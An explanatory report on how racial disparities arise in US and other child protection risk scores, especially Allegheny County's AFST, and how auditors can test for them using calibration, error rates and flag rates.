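# Racial disparities in child protection risk scores: how they arise and how to test for them

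## How the scores are used and what it means to amplify a disparity

A child protection risk score ranks children named in reports of abuse or neglect by their predicted chance of a later outcome, most often removal from home into foster care. A statistical model computes the score from records that public agencies already hold, such as earlier reports about the family, jail bookings and mental health treatment. Some US agencies show the score to the staff who decide which reports to investigate. Supporters expect the scores to make those decisions more accurate and consistent. The records come from systems that deal with Black families more often than with White families, and critics fear that a model trained on these records will entrench or widen that imbalance.

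Most of the evidence compares Black and White children in the United States and may not apply to other groups or countries. Much of it comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the AFST as the first automated predictive model to aid decisions in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county.

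### From the call to a removal

Suppose a teacher in Pennsylvania calls a hotline because a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call becomes a referral, which is a report alleging abuse or neglect. State staff first sort it into one of two legal categories. "Child protective services" referrals allege abuse or severe neglect, while "general protective services" referrals mostly allege less severe neglect. The teacher's call would probably fall into the second category.

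A referral's category determines whether the county has a choice about investigating. Under state law, an allegation of abuse is enough by itself to require an investigation, which the county must begin within 24 hours, so hotline staff have no further say. The AFST scores these referrals too, but nobody uses the score to decide whether to investigate. These referrals made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015, according to *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the county's original account of how the tool works.

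For the teacher's referral, a county hotline worker (the screener) collects more detail from the caller, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends either opening an investigation (screening in) or closing the referral without one (screening out). A supervisor reviews the recommendation and approves the decision. In some cases, such as when the allegations affect a child aged three or younger, staff visit the family before deciding. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the AFST, the county screened out 52% of general protective services referrals.

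If the county screens the referral in, it goes to an investigator in a regional office who took no part in the screening decision. The investigator visits the home, speaks to relatives and teachers, may gather medical information, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can bring monitoring by a social worker and voluntary or mandatory services. Removing a child requires a court order, which a judge can grant during the investigation or after a case has opened if there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety. Of the general protective services referrals from 2010 to 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, the county screened in 44%, and about 5% led to the removal of at least one child within three months.

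The score enters this sequence only at the screening decision. Investigators and caseworkers do not see it, according to a 2024 summary of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. (A Pittsburgh family lawyer has said she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score in court in about 2018. County officials said they could not imagine how that would happen.) The score can still change who loses a child to foster care, because it changes which families an investigator visits.

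### What the AFST computes

The AFST draws on linked county records about everyone named in a referral: the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the home. The records cover past contact with child protection, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health services. For the first version, the developers built more than 800 variables from these sources and from public benefits data, and gave 112 of them a non-zero weight.

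The model does not use race as a predictor. The county had been willing to include it if doing so made the model substantively more accurate, and the developers tested whether it would. Of the children connected with a death or near-death from maltreatment, 49% would have been placed in the highest risk group whether or not the model included race. The make-up of the risk groups did change. With race included, Black children were 56% of the highest group and 15% of the lowest; without it, they were 51% and 19%. Vaithianathan and colleagues recommended leaving race out, but warned that it would still have an influence through predictors that correlate with it, such as criminal justice history. Screeners also often know a child's race from the caller's description or the linked records.

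The target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, has changed since the launch. The first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the referral in, and the other whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened it out. The second version replaced it in late 2018 and kept only the foster care model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that a high score for repeat referral could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue. The new version also dropped public benefits data and added birth records and the allegations.

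The words "if screened in" refer to the records used to train the model. For the second version, the developers had 82,211 records, each representing one child in one referral, but trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 that the county had investigated. The finished model scores every child, including those whom the county would previously have screened out.

Each child receives a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The scores rank children by predicted risk, so a 20 means that a child is in the top 5%, not that removal is likely. In the data behind the first version, 22% of children in the highest risk group (about a quarter of referrals) entered foster care within two years, compared with 2% of those in the lowest.

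Sources disagree about whether the first version used probit or logistic regression, but the evidence for probit is stronger. The 2017 report sets out the estimation step by step as a probit regression and concludes that the county implemented "a probit model with no race variables", although a passage on later experiments loosely calls the same model logistic. The 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues calls it logistic regression. Both methods multiply each predictor by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum z into a probability between 0 and 1. Probit uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ(z), and logistic regression uses 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two curves are so similar that they usually rank cases in almost the same order, so the choice between them matters little to the debate about race. The second version used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights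 and sets many of them to zero, and it kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. A third version followed in 2019.

### Default decisions and overrides

For most referrals the score is only information, but extreme scores come with a default decision. In the first version, a removal score above a set threshold produced a "mandatory screen-in" alert. Despite the name, a supervisor could override the alert, and the county documented and reviewed each override.

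The second version introduced a high-risk protocol and, slightly later, a low-risk one. The high-risk protocol applies when the top score is 18 or more and the referral includes a child aged 16 or under (the county's 2024 summary says under 16). The screener then sees a notice instead of the score, the software sets the decision to screen in, and a supervisor who disagrees must justify the override in writing. The low-risk protocol originally recommended screening out referrals with a top score below 11 and no child under 12. At that stage, the high-risk protocol covered 24% of referrals and the low-risk protocol 4%. The other 72% had a score but no recommendation.

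In October 2019 the county extended the low-risk protocol to top scores of up to 12, if every child is at least seven. The low-risk default of no investigation takes less paperwork to reverse. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a screener can screen in a low-risk referral without a supervisor's special approval. The county says supervisors regularly override the defaults.

### The disparities that already exist

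Racial gaps in American child protection are large whether or not agencies use a risk score. By age 18, Black children are 88% more likely than White children to have been the subject of a maltreatment investigation and more than twice as likely to have entered foster care, according to the national studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. In 2019, U.S. agencies identified 13.8 of every 1,000 Black children as victims of maltreatment, compared with 7.8 per 1,000 White children.

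Allegheny County's population is 13.5% Black, yet about half of its referrals involve a Black child. The population figure includes residents of all ages, and a referral is counted if any child on it is Black, but the gap is far too large for these counting rules to explain. It arises before a screener or a score has any influence.

Screening added to the disparity. Before the AFST, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Some of that gap might reflect real differences in risk, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared referrals with the same AFST score, which they calculated retrospectively, and found a gap of 6 points. They then estimated that the unwarranted disparity, meaning the difference in decisions between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, was 8.8 to 10.5 points. They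 could not observe that potential directly, so they used whether a child would be removed within six months if left at home. Removal is itself a decision by the child protection system, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well removal reflects the potential for maltreatment.

Researchers disagree about how much of the overall gap comes from unequal treatment. Poverty is closely tied to maltreatment, and some studies find that the gap shrinks or reverses after adjusting for income. But research in Michigan found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

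### Three claims about race and risk scores

People who call a risk score racially biased may mean that it gives Black children higher scores, that it is wrong about them more often, or that using it leads the agency to treat them more unequally than before. Each claim needs different evidence.

Higher scores for one group are the easiest to check, because this requires only the scores. The usual measure is the flag rate, the share of a group whose score is above the high-risk threshold. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that the AFST placed 32.5% of Black children referred for neglect in the mandatory screen-in range between August 2016 and May 2018, compared with 20.8% of White children (Associated Press, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). The county did not dispute the numbers.

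Checking whether a score makes more mistakes for one racial group than another also requires data on outcomes. The false positive rate is the share of children who were flagged among those who did not later have the predicted outcome, and the false negative rate is the share who were not flagged among those who did. Either rate can be higher for one group than for another.

The third claim is that the score amplifies the disparity, meaning the agency's decisions are more unequal with the score than they would be without it. Testing this requires knowing what the staff would have decided without the score, and that can't be determined from the scores.

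A hypothetical example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A county receives 100 referrals for Black children and 100 for White children, one child per referral. Its model flags 40 of the Black children and 20 of the White children.

| | Black children (of 100) | White children (of 100) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 40 | 20 | 20 |
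| Investigated without the score | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Investigated with the score | 55 | 40 | 15 |

Before they had the model's scores, screeners investigated 36 of the 40 Black children it would have flagged and 11 of the 20 White children it would have flagged. They also investigated 24 of the 60 unflagged Black children and 24 of the 80 unflagged White children, for a total of 60 Black and 35 White children. With the scores, they investigate every flagged child and a quarter of the others, which comes to 55 Black children (40 flagged and 15 unflagged) and 40 White children (20 flagged and 20 unflagged). The number of investigations stays at 95, but the gap between the two groups' investigation rates falls from 25 points to 15, even though the model flags Black children at twice the rate of White children.

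The errors can also be unequal. Suppose that 20 of the Black children and 10 of the White children would go on to be removed, and that the model flags 16 and 8 of them, missing a fifth in each group. It also flags 24 of the remaining 80 Black children and 12 of the remaining 90 White children, for false positive rates of 30% and 13%. A critic could fairly object to that difference while agreeing that the model had narrowed the gap in investigations.

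If the screeners had originally investigated 50 Black and 45 White children instead, the gap would have been 5 points, and the same model, used in the same way, would have tripled it. Flag rates and error rates are the same in both versions of the county, so an audit of the score alone could not distinguish them.

Published comparisons do not always use the decisions that staff would have made unaided. One study described by the Associated Press asked what would happen if the AFST made every screening decision itself, at a comparable overall rate. It would have investigated two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. County officials called the research hypothetical, because staff make the decisions. The result is relevant to an agency that is thinking of automating screening, but it does not show whether giving the score to Allegheny's screeners made their decisions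 more or less equal. (Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the gaps narrowed.)

The alternative to a score also varies from place to place. Allegheny's screeners previously had no risk assessment tool. They could consult the same county records, but nothing ensured that they weighed them consistently. A father's recent arrest might count heavily in one referral and not at all in another. The developers calculated that staff were screening out 25% of the referrals that the first version of the score would put in its highest risk group and screening in 24% of those in its lowest. By contrast, about two-thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a tool for which workers enter the answers themselves. The same model could therefore reduce disparities compared with unaided judgment but increase them compared with a good checklist.

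A smaller gap is not always better for the families concerned. In the invented county, five fewer Black children and five more White children face an investigation. Whether that is good depends on which children they are, since an investigation can protect a child in danger but can also frighten and intrude on a family needlessly.

### Where agencies use the scores now

The AFST remains in use, and the county has advised other jurisdictions considering similar models. By 2024 the places using such decision aids included Los Angeles County and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado.

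The federal government now promotes predictive risk models. On March 5, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the agency responsible for federal child welfare programs, published an issue brief recommending them for hotline screening, supervising open investigations and several other tasks. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that the models are more accurate and consistent than manual tools and have "the potential to improve child safety" and reduce disparities. This claim is about decisions made with the models, so different flag rates across racial groups would not be enough to refute it. In May, ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilot projects, and recipients can use the money for evaluation, among other activities. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a notice from a federal advice service for welfare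 programs, lists the recipients as the District of Columbia, eight states and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma.

In 2018, Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool, which was inspired by the AFST. The state restricted the model to internal child welfare data and built in a "fairness correction" to address racial bias, but it stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022 and replaced it with Structured Decision Making (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Officials told staff that the change would reduce disparities in who is investigated. A spokesman declined to describe any disparities that had influenced the decision, so the decision does not establish whether the tool had widened them.

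California dropped its model before using it to make any screening decisions. The state spent $195,273 on a two-year grant to develop the concept with Putnam-Hornstein's team and examined how the model might affect racial equity. A spokesman told the Associated Press that "these findings resulted in the state ceasing exploration." California's concerns were therefore about how the model might affect disparities, not about a measured effect.

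## How unequal records and design choices enter a score

The AFST gives high scores to a larger share of Black children than of White children, although it does not use race. Some of that difference may reflect real danger to children, and some can come from developers' choices about which outcome to predict, which records to use, and how to turn several children's scores into the one number a screener sees.

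### Predicting removal instead of harm

No agency has a complete record of which children have suffered harm. Agencies know what their own staff and the courts decided, so developers train models to predict those decisions. Allegheny County's AFST predicts removal from home, as an older county page makes clear, although the county's current page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." Removal and harm differ whenever the county removes a child who was safe or leaves a child in danger. If the county makes these mistakes at different rates for Black and White children, the model learns the difference.

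Suppose a county has 1,000 White and 1,000 Black children, and 100 in each group suffer serious harm. The agency removes 60% of the harmed White children and 80% of the harmed Black children. It also removes 1% of the other White children and 3% of the other Black children.

| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suffered harm | 100 | 100 |
| Suffered harm and left home | 60 | 80 |
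| Suffered no harm but left home | 9 | 27 |
| All removals | 69 (6.9%) | 107 (10.7%) |

More generally, let h be the share of children who suffer harm, d the share of those children whom the agency removes, and m the share of other children whom it removes. The removal rate is hd + (1 − h)m. A model that predicts removal perfectly will score the Black group 55% higher on average (10.7 ÷ 6.9), although harm is equally common in both groups. Tests that compare the scores with recorded removals, such as calibration by race, would show nothing wrong.

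The model's mistakes hurt Black and White children in different ways. It gives high scores to 27 Black children and 9 White children who suffered no harm. It also gives low scores to more harmed White children than harmed Black children, 40 compared with 20, because the agency used to overlook harmed White children.

Some targets carry more of this bias than others. Custody disputes were one reason why the AFST's developers dropped repeat referral as a target. Another, according to *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023), was that prejudice affected who got reported, so a model of future referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. Removal requires a judge's approval, which should filter out many malicious or trivial reports. But a judge sees only the families that a caller, a screener and an investigator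 have already selected.

Developers may also choose a target because it is easy to predict. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national model in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Every month it produces lists of high-risk children for local offices in pilot areas. Eticas, the auditing organization behind the paper, examined the model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for it. The developers had tested five targets and picked entry into a program that separates children from their families because the model predicted it best, though it was not the closest to the rights violations the system is meant to prevent. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a program, because the program has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

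The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The July 2026 paper gives the main findings without naming the country, so outsiders cannot check them against the original report or the data.

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), uses a narrower target. Since 2018 it has used a model to choose open investigations for extra review. The model predicts substantiated allegations of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). This target excludes neglect, the category staff can most easily confuse with poverty. It still depends on who reports a family and whether an investigator finds the allegation convincing.

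### Which families the records cover

A parent who sees a therapist through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, may leave a record in Allegheny County's data, while a parent with the same condition who pays privately probably will not. Eubanks (2018), whose book *Automating Inequality* criticized the AFST, wrote that the county "readily admits" that the tool oversamples households on public assistance. The county disputes other parts of the book. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how Allegheny's screeners responded to the scores, raises the concern that relying on such a tool could disadvantage people because they once asked the government for help.

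The most detailed evidence on these records comes from the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, obtained anonymized records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, along with the model's weights and three months of data from early 2021, when the tool was in use. They analyzed a slightly updated form of the AFST's second version. They compared referrals that listed at least one Black person with all others, so the comparison group is "non-Black," not White.

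Many of the variables record whether a person has *ever* had contact with a public system. The auditors found large differences in how often these flags applied:

| Someone on the referral had ever | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Been eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The jail flag applies whatever the charge was and whether or not a conviction followed. All of these families had already been reported to the hotline, so the differences come on top of the gap in who gets reported. The way the auditors defined a Black household may exaggerate them somewhat. The more people a referral lists, the more likely it is to include someone Black and the more likely it is to include someone with a record. (The second version of the AFST dropped some of the benefits data but, by the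 auditors' account, not all of it.)

The auditors then retrained the model without the "ever" flags. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care above a randomly chosen child who did not. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the model ranked only about two more pairs in every 1,000 correctly with the flags than without them.

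This result weakens one of the county's main arguments for the tool. In its response to an ethical review (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Ethical Analysis*, 2019), the county agreed that failing to use the most accurate way of predicting risk would itself be ethically troubling. That may be a good reason to prefer a model to unaided judgment, but it does little to justify keeping variables that barely improve the model's accuracy. However, the AUC averages over the whole ranking, so it could hide a larger loss of accuracy among the highest scores.

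Removing the flags also did little to reduce the racial gap. Among referrals that listed five or more people, the high-risk protocol would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the flags, the gap was still 15.6 points.

The county has not answered the audit in detail. The ACLU asked it for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when the paper came out. In a statement that Fortune (2023) published that January, the county said it was "not aware of any concerns about the inclusion of these variables" from earlier evaluations or community feedback. Ho and Burke report in *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* that in March a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms.

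The county defended its use of data linked to disability. The auditors had found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioral health services. Use of those services added between zero and three points to a score out of 20. The county replied that such data can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. But the outcome the model predicts is removal. Traci LaLiberte, a disability researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Ho and Burke that there is no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. If she is right, these variables help the model predict what the agency will do rather than which children are in danger.

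Missing records, by contrast, can make a child look safe. In the Latin American model, children who were citizens received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suspect that the data underrepresent migrant children, many of whom lack a national identification number, and think these children are probably at higher risk. The model also had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. It scored children aged 16 and 17 and children with no parental information, although the developers had left both groups out of the training data.

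### Why leaving race out does not remove it

Other variables can carry much of the same information as race. In the invented county, the agency removes 10.7% of Black children and 6.9% of White children. Suppose 800 of the Black children and 200 of the White children live in the north, and the rest live in the south. Harm is equally common in both places. The removal rate is 0.8 × 10.7% + 0.2 × 6.9%, or 9.9%, in the north and 7.7% in the south.

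A model that uses only where each child lives will give every northern child a risk of 9.9% and every southern child a risk of 7.7%. The average is then 9.5% for Black children and 8.1% for White children. Leaving race out reduces the gap from 3.8 points to 1.4, but this one variable preserves more than a third of it. Several such variables together could preserve most of it. The model also gives White children in the north a higher risk than their own removal rate, because most of their neighbors are Black.

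The Latin American developers deliberately left indigenous status out of their model, but the auditors still reported predicted risk of 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for other children. These figures are apparently ratios, since the figure for teenagers in the same analysis is 1.8, which is too high for a probability. If so, non-indigenous children received high-risk predictions about 78% as often as indigenous children. The ratio covers only predictions, so it cannot show whether indigenous children also faced more danger. Leaving out indigenous status made the disparity harder to monitor, and the auditors advised the government to record children's indigenous status for evaluation only.

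Studies in New Zealand also left ethnicity out. In one of them, Māori children made up 69% of those with the top 5% of scores but 61% of those known to have been maltreated by age two. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis treat the difference as a warning sign, but by itself it is weak evidence of bias because the two figures describe different groups. If Māori families are especially common among those with the most severe problems, an accurate model could produce the same pattern.

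New York's agency identified possible sources of racial bias in its own model, according to an internal technical audit that The Markup obtained through a public records request and described in *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The model used 279 variables, including the mother's age, the number of siblings and the caretaker's physical and mental health. It did not use race, but the auditors wrote that it used "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)." These included the family's borough and community district. The auditors also thought the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" because the agency investigates some groups disproportionately.

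The same document describes "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups," according to Defector, an online magazine sharply critical of the agency. ACS attributed the variation partly to genuine differences between groups and partly to bias. Neither article estimates how much each contributes.

The agency argues that the alternatives to the model are worse. Its auditors found that the model identified past cases of severe harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. According to Vice, officials also told the state comptroller that the model produced fewer false positives than experienced caseworkers and was "more equitable across race/ethnicity." This claim is compatible with the audit, because a model can contain stand-ins for race and still be less biased than the staff. But without published figures, outsiders cannot judge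 how large the improvement was.

The New York score also affects families less directly than the AFST. ACS uses it to select about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for a quality review, and neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score. A review can still lead to more interviews or a consultation with the agency's lawyers. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the review affects case outcomes, including whether a child is removed.

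ACS has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. According to the city's 2026 description, the model uses only the agency's own administrative data. The description does not list the variables, so the public cannot tell whether geography is still among them. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them.

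Developers can remove the most obvious stand-ins for race. The AFST's developers left criminal history, ZIP codes and other geographic indicators out of their Los Angeles County tool because residents feared that it would reinforce racial bias. According to Ho and Burke, the developers continued to use such data in the Pittsburgh area.

### How past contact raises later scores

In the Latin American model, children were almost nine times more likely to receive a high-risk prediction if a family member had passed through the child protection agency. The New York model in The Markup's report used the number of calls about a child and the length of those calls in minutes. According to Defector, it also used past involvement that had led to no finding of abuse or neglect.

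A request for help can therefore raise a family's score years later. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes a mother in the Bronx who went to the police to report an assault by her child's father. An officer passed her account to the child abuse hotline, and ACS caseworkers arrived that night. They did not substantiate any maltreatment, but they referred her to support services. Another ACS model, which predicts repeat maltreatment, uses at least 70 items from the assessments caseworkers complete during such services, and at least 21 more that count enrollments in therapy programs. Washington interviewed 13 Black parents, which is enough to show how this happens but too few to estimate how often.

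The effect of counting past contact on racial gaps depends on whether the groups still face different treatment. Suppose a family with no investigation last year has a probability *a* of facing one this year, and an investigation last year adds 40 percentage points. In the long run, the share of families investigated each year, p, satisfies p = a + 0.4p, so p = a/0.6. If *a* is 15% for Black families and 10% for White families, the long-run rates are 25% and 16.7%. Counting past contact widens the gap from 5 points to 8.3 but leaves the ratio between the groups at 1.5.

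If *a* is the same for both groups, any gap left over from the past shrinks by 60% a year and eventually disappears. This feedback can magnify a continuing difference between the groups, but it cannot sustain a gap by itself. An "ever" flag, by contrast, never expires, so an old, biased decision can affect a family's score for as long as the model uses the flag.

Feedback did not begin with algorithms. Allegheny officials point out that the AFST uses information that social workers can already look up, and a screener may well hold a family's history against it. A past investigation can also be a sign of real danger, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept. But a model applies the same weight to that history every time, including when a screener would have dismissed it as the work of a vindictive ex-partner. The score can also affect the data used to train its successor, because it influences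 which families the agency investigates and therefore which removals can occur. (This is part of the problem of selective labels.)

### One score for the whole household

The ACLU paper gives a hypothetical example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose AFST scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the screener does not see that child's score of 5 because the 15-year-old's score puts the entire referral under the high-risk protocol.

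Taking the maximum raises scores most for families with many children. Each of the 20 scores covers about 5% of children, so roughly 15% score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children would score 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ. This is 15% for an only child, 28% for two children, 39% for three and 48% for four. Siblings share parents and many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller. Household size also matters because each additional person on a referral might have been in jail or on probation.

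The ACLU and HRDAG measured the effect of the household rule using the developers' test data. When every child kept an individual score, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received each score, except for 1 and 20. When the auditors applied the household rule, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. The number of children does not fully explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households with the same number of children.

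The county has a practical reason for considering every child. Under a policy that predates the AFST, its staff must assess all the children on a referral, and the county describes the choice of which child to label the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary" in its documentation. An investigator who visits the five-year-old will also meet the 15-year-old. Still, the county could have shown a separate score for each child, so that the screener could see how the predicted risk differs between them.

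The rule also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers generally reported its accuracy for individual children, but screeners receive one result per household. When the auditors tested versions closer to how staff use the tool, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences in performance. New York's tool also ranks each investigation by its highest-risk child.

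### Bias or greater need?

The records might differ mainly because some children face more danger. Black families in the United States have higher poverty rates than White families, and poverty can make a home less safe. On this view, when a model gives more Black children high scores, the scores reflect real danger, and lowering them would leave some of those children unprotected.

Removal records alone cannot show whether a group's higher average score reflects biased decisions or a greater risk of harm. Suppose the invented county treats everyone alike, removing 60% of harmed children and 1% of the others, but 164 of the 1,000 Black children suffer harm instead of 100. It will then remove 10.7% of Black children, the same share as when harm was equal and its decisions were biased. A model trained to predict removal would give the Black group the same higher average score in both cases,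 although the group's risk of harm is higher only in this one.

There is evidence that agencies treat families unequally. In a racial equity audit that ACS commissioned in 2020, employees described "preferential treatment to white parents," according to The Bronx Defenders (2025), an organization that represents parents against the agency. These employees know the system well, but their testimony cannot show how much of the gap such treatment causes. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a different screening tool, Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with the same risk score, though they were a small part of the sample. This comparison understates the unequal treatment if the scores already exaggerate the danger to Black children, and overstates it if workers knew about real dangers that the scores missed.

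The evidence linking poverty to investigations and risk scores is hard to interpret. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) found that investigations were heavily concentrated in low-income, non-White neighborhoods. In the Latin American model, predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model worked as a poverty detector. But poorer children would also have higher scores if poverty put them in greater danger.

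Some records make it especially hard to tell danger from deprivation. According to Defector, one of the New York variables is whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs for food, clothing, shelter or medical care. The label covers both a parent who cannot afford enough food and one who withholds it. The child may be hungry in either case, but money would solve the first problem and might not help with the second.

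Adjusting for income does not separate bias from need. If the racial gap disappears among families with the same income, the reason may be that poor children face more danger, or that the agency treats poor parents more harshly whatever their race. In the second case, the agency's decisions would still be unfair, and they would harm Black families disproportionately because a larger share of them are poor.

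A better test would use a measure of harm that does not depend on the agency's decisions. Suppose hospitals treat a quarter of harmed children in each group for serious injuries. They would see 25 Black and 25 White children in the county with biased removals, and 41 Black and 25 White children in the county with greater need. Allegheny County's list of research on the AFST includes a 2020 study that compared scores with hospital visits for injuries, so agencies can link such data. The test works only if harm is equally likely to bring Black and White children to a hospital. It should also count injuries rather than doctors' suspicions of abuse, since doctors may be quicker to suspect Black parents. However, injuries reveal little about neglect, which makes up most of the referrals the AFST helps to screen.

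Agencies could test their own decisions more directly by giving staff identical case files with the family's race and address either shown or hidden. If staff recommended removal more often when they knew a family was Black, greater need could not explain the difference. To study the role of poverty, researchers could randomly give some families cash and track recorded neglect and independent measures of the children's health. If recorded neglect fell but health stayed the same, the agency had probably been recording poverty as neglect. If recorded neglect fell and health improved, poverty had probably been harming the children.

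## Comparing calibration, error rates and flag rates by race

Most audits of a risk score start with data the agency already has, because hospital records and experiments with case files take time to arrange. The auditor uses the scores, the later removals and each child's recorded race to check how well the scores match the removals in each racial group. This check treats the removals as correct decisions, even if they were biased. People can also disagree about whether the score is fair, because it can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

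### Setting up an audit

The auditor first needs records of children that the developers did not use to build the model. A model fits the quirks of its training data, so testing it on the same records makes it look more accurate than it is. Including siblings of children in the training data can have the same effect, because a county that removes one child often removes the others.

The developers of the first version of the AFST held back 30% of the records at random for testing, which left some siblings from the same referral on both sides of the split. They also used all the records, including those held back, to choose the model's variables. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes and corrects both errors. The original report had put the AUC between 0.77 and 0.78, while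 a copy of the model built without the errors reached 0.74. The errors affected the estimate of how accurate the scores were but did not change any family's score.

Next, the auditor sets the outcome window. To allow for the AFST's two-year window, the developers of the second version used referrals up to July 31, 2014 and followed the children until July 31, 2016. A shorter window would have included fewer removals and lowered the base rate, the share of children who have the outcome. The auditor also needs a threshold above which a child counts as flagged, preferably one that triggers an action in practice, and a rule for assigning each child or referral to a racial group.

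The last step is to calculate each measure by group, with a margin of error. For a rate r observed among n children, an approximate 95% confidence interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). Some auditors resample the data instead. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines a model that predicts whether reunifying children with their families will succeed. It averages the model's error rates over 200 random subsamples and repeats the analysis at three thresholds.

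### What each measure counts

Suppose a model scores every child as high or low and flags those who score high. An auditor follows 900 children in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later removed | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged, not removed | 150 | 50 |
| Not flagged, later removed | 30 | 40 |
| Not flagged, not removed | 570 | 760 |
| All children | 900 | 900 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

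| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | removed ÷ all children | 20% | 10% |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all children | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Precision | flagged and removed ÷ flagged | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | flagged and not removed ÷ not removed | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| False negative rate | not flagged and removed ÷ removed | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| AUC | chance that a removed child outscores one who was not removed, counting ties as half | 0.81 | 0.75 |

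The score is calibrated by race, because the county removed 50% of high-scoring children and 5% of low-scoring children in both groups. Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s, where Y = 1 means that the county removed the child, S is the score and G is the group. Without calibration, a screener who treated identical scores alike would investigate children in one group at a lower level of risk than children in the other.

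However, a bad model can easily be calibrated. Suppose the developers discarded everything they knew about group B and gave all 900 children in it a score meaning "10% risk." The county removes 90 of them, or 10%, so the score is still calibrated. But it now flags nobody in group B, so it misses all 90. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such changes can preserve calibration while greatly increasing disparities.

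Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so low precision means many investigations for each removal the model predicts correctly. It doesn't measure outcomes for children below the threshold. Precision is most useful for comparing tools that flag the same number of children. In a California study summarized by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 74.9% of the children a predictive model ranked in the top 7% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group identified by the Structured Decision Making tool.

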